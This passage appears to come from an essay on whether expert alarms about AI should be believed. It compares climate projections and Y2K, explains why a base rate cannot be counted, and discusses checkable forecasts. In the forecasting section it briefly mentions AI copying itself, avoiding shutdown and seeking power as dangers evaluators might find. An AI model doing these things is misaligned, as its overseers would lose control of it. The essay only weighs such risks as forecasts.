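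*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared climate scientists' projections with what followed and argued that the scientists had tended to understate the changes, though critics accused them of alarmism throughout. Assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had underpredicted at least some key features of warming, and had overpredicted less often. The paper calls this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and discusses predictions of Arctic ozone loss and of the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. It suggests that the tendency comes partly from the values of science. Scientists learn to be restrained, sceptical and dispassionate, so they demand stronger evidence for a frightening result than for a dull one.

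This is the best precedent for Jacob Coxon's complaint that AI researchers tone down their fears in public. But Brysse and colleagues chose their cases to explore the tendency to understate, so the cases can't show how common it is. The understatement also appeared particularly in the panel's formal assessments, which large teams of scientists write together, and writing by committee tends to remove drama. The alarm about AI in September 2026 came from individuals posting on X, where drama helps a message spread. If the climate case applies to AI at all, it applies better to cautious official reports than to those posts.

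Climate scientists also had an established physical theory to work from. Physicists had understood since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide traps heat, and each decade's temperatures tested the theory a little further. AI researchers have no comparable theory for estimating how likely a very capable AI is to turn against people.

### The year 2000 problem: a warning that may have worked

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. From the early 1990s programmers warned that systems would fail when the date changed. By the end of the decade, people feared for banks, power grids, hospitals and aircraft, and some expected a worldwide recession. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the worse failures was at a hospital in Sheffield,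 where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

Programmers who had spent years on repairs took the quiet New Year of 2000 as proof that their work had succeeded, while many other people thought it proved there had never been much to fear. Either explanation would have led to a quiet day, so the outcome couldn't show which was right.

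Italy and Russia did much less to prepare for Y2K than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending on preparation was wasted. But they depended less on old computer systems, and they benefited from corrected software that others had already paid for. The fault was real, since anyone could set a test machine's clock forward and watch a program fail, but nobody could test whether thousands of such failures at once would bring down an economy. As with AI, the experts could demonstrate the technical part of the warning but had to guess at the social part.

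A warning about AI could, in the same way, prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. In the 2023 project with the sceptics, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4. They thought alarm was already reducing the danger. If governments now slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, people will argue about whether the danger was ever real, and they may never find out.

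### Why there is no base rate

How often experts' past alarms proved right depends on who chooses the cases, even when every case is real. The three cases above give one clear success, one fear that faded and one that nobody can score. Recht would add Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which gave similar fears the authority of a computer simulation. With those two counted as failures, experts were clearly right in one case out of five. Someone else could add the chemists who warned about the ozone layer and the doctors who warned about leaded petrol, and get three out of seven.

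Memory makes the selection worse. People remember warnings that came true disastrously and warnings that became ridiculous, but forget those that quietly led a regulator to change a rule and those that were ignored without consequence. A fair count would need a list of every serious expert warning, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. It would also have to distinguish claims by strength, since "we can't rule this out", which is roughly what the biologists said, is a much weaker claim than Ehrlich's.

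Predictions of extinction are also hard to judge by their track record, because only survivors can check it. If experts on each of a thousand planets correctly say there is a 10% chance that a new technology will kill everyone, about a hundred planets will die. On the other nine hundred, people will look back at a warning that didn't come true, and some will conclude that experts always exaggerate, even though the experts were right about the risk. So the fact that no prediction of human extinction has ever come true is not evidence for or against such predictions, because survivors would see the same record whether the true risk had been 10% or zero.

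### Predictions that someone can check

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so the next best test is how accurately worried and unworried forecasters predict nearer events that they disagree about. If both groups give an event a 50% chance, its outcome can't show which group is more accurate, however important the event is.

Most of the predictions with dates attached are about capability. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so its members could be clearly wrong within 13 months. The next questions from the Persuasion Tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Short-range capability forecasts can be quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* singles out one bad miss,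 a test of hacking skill on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. Many of those forecasters had misjudged the companies as well as the models, because they assumed that labs would be reluctant to report high scores.

Forecasts about control bear more directly on catastrophe. In 2023, the worried group and the sceptics looked for questions that would narrow their disagreement. The most useful one they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would move them. Even so, the participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The worried group was mostly waiting to see whether alignment research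 succeeds, while the sceptics were waiting to see whether AI seeks power in harmful ways or helps to create lethal technology.

A few people have made near-term forecasts of disaster itself. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from going about their lives normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of something like a major war. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that safety researchers bury claims like this under dry qualifiers. But this forecast is unusually easy to check, because it includes disasters that many people would survive.

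A year without a disaster of the kind Shlegeris describes would count only slightly against his forecast. Suppose an observer thinks the true risk for the year is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. If the year passes without such a disaster, the observer should give the 20% view a 44% chance of being right. If Shlegeris repeated the forecast every year and five years in a row passed without one, that chance would fall to about 25%. If a disaster happened in the first year, the chance would rise above 99%.
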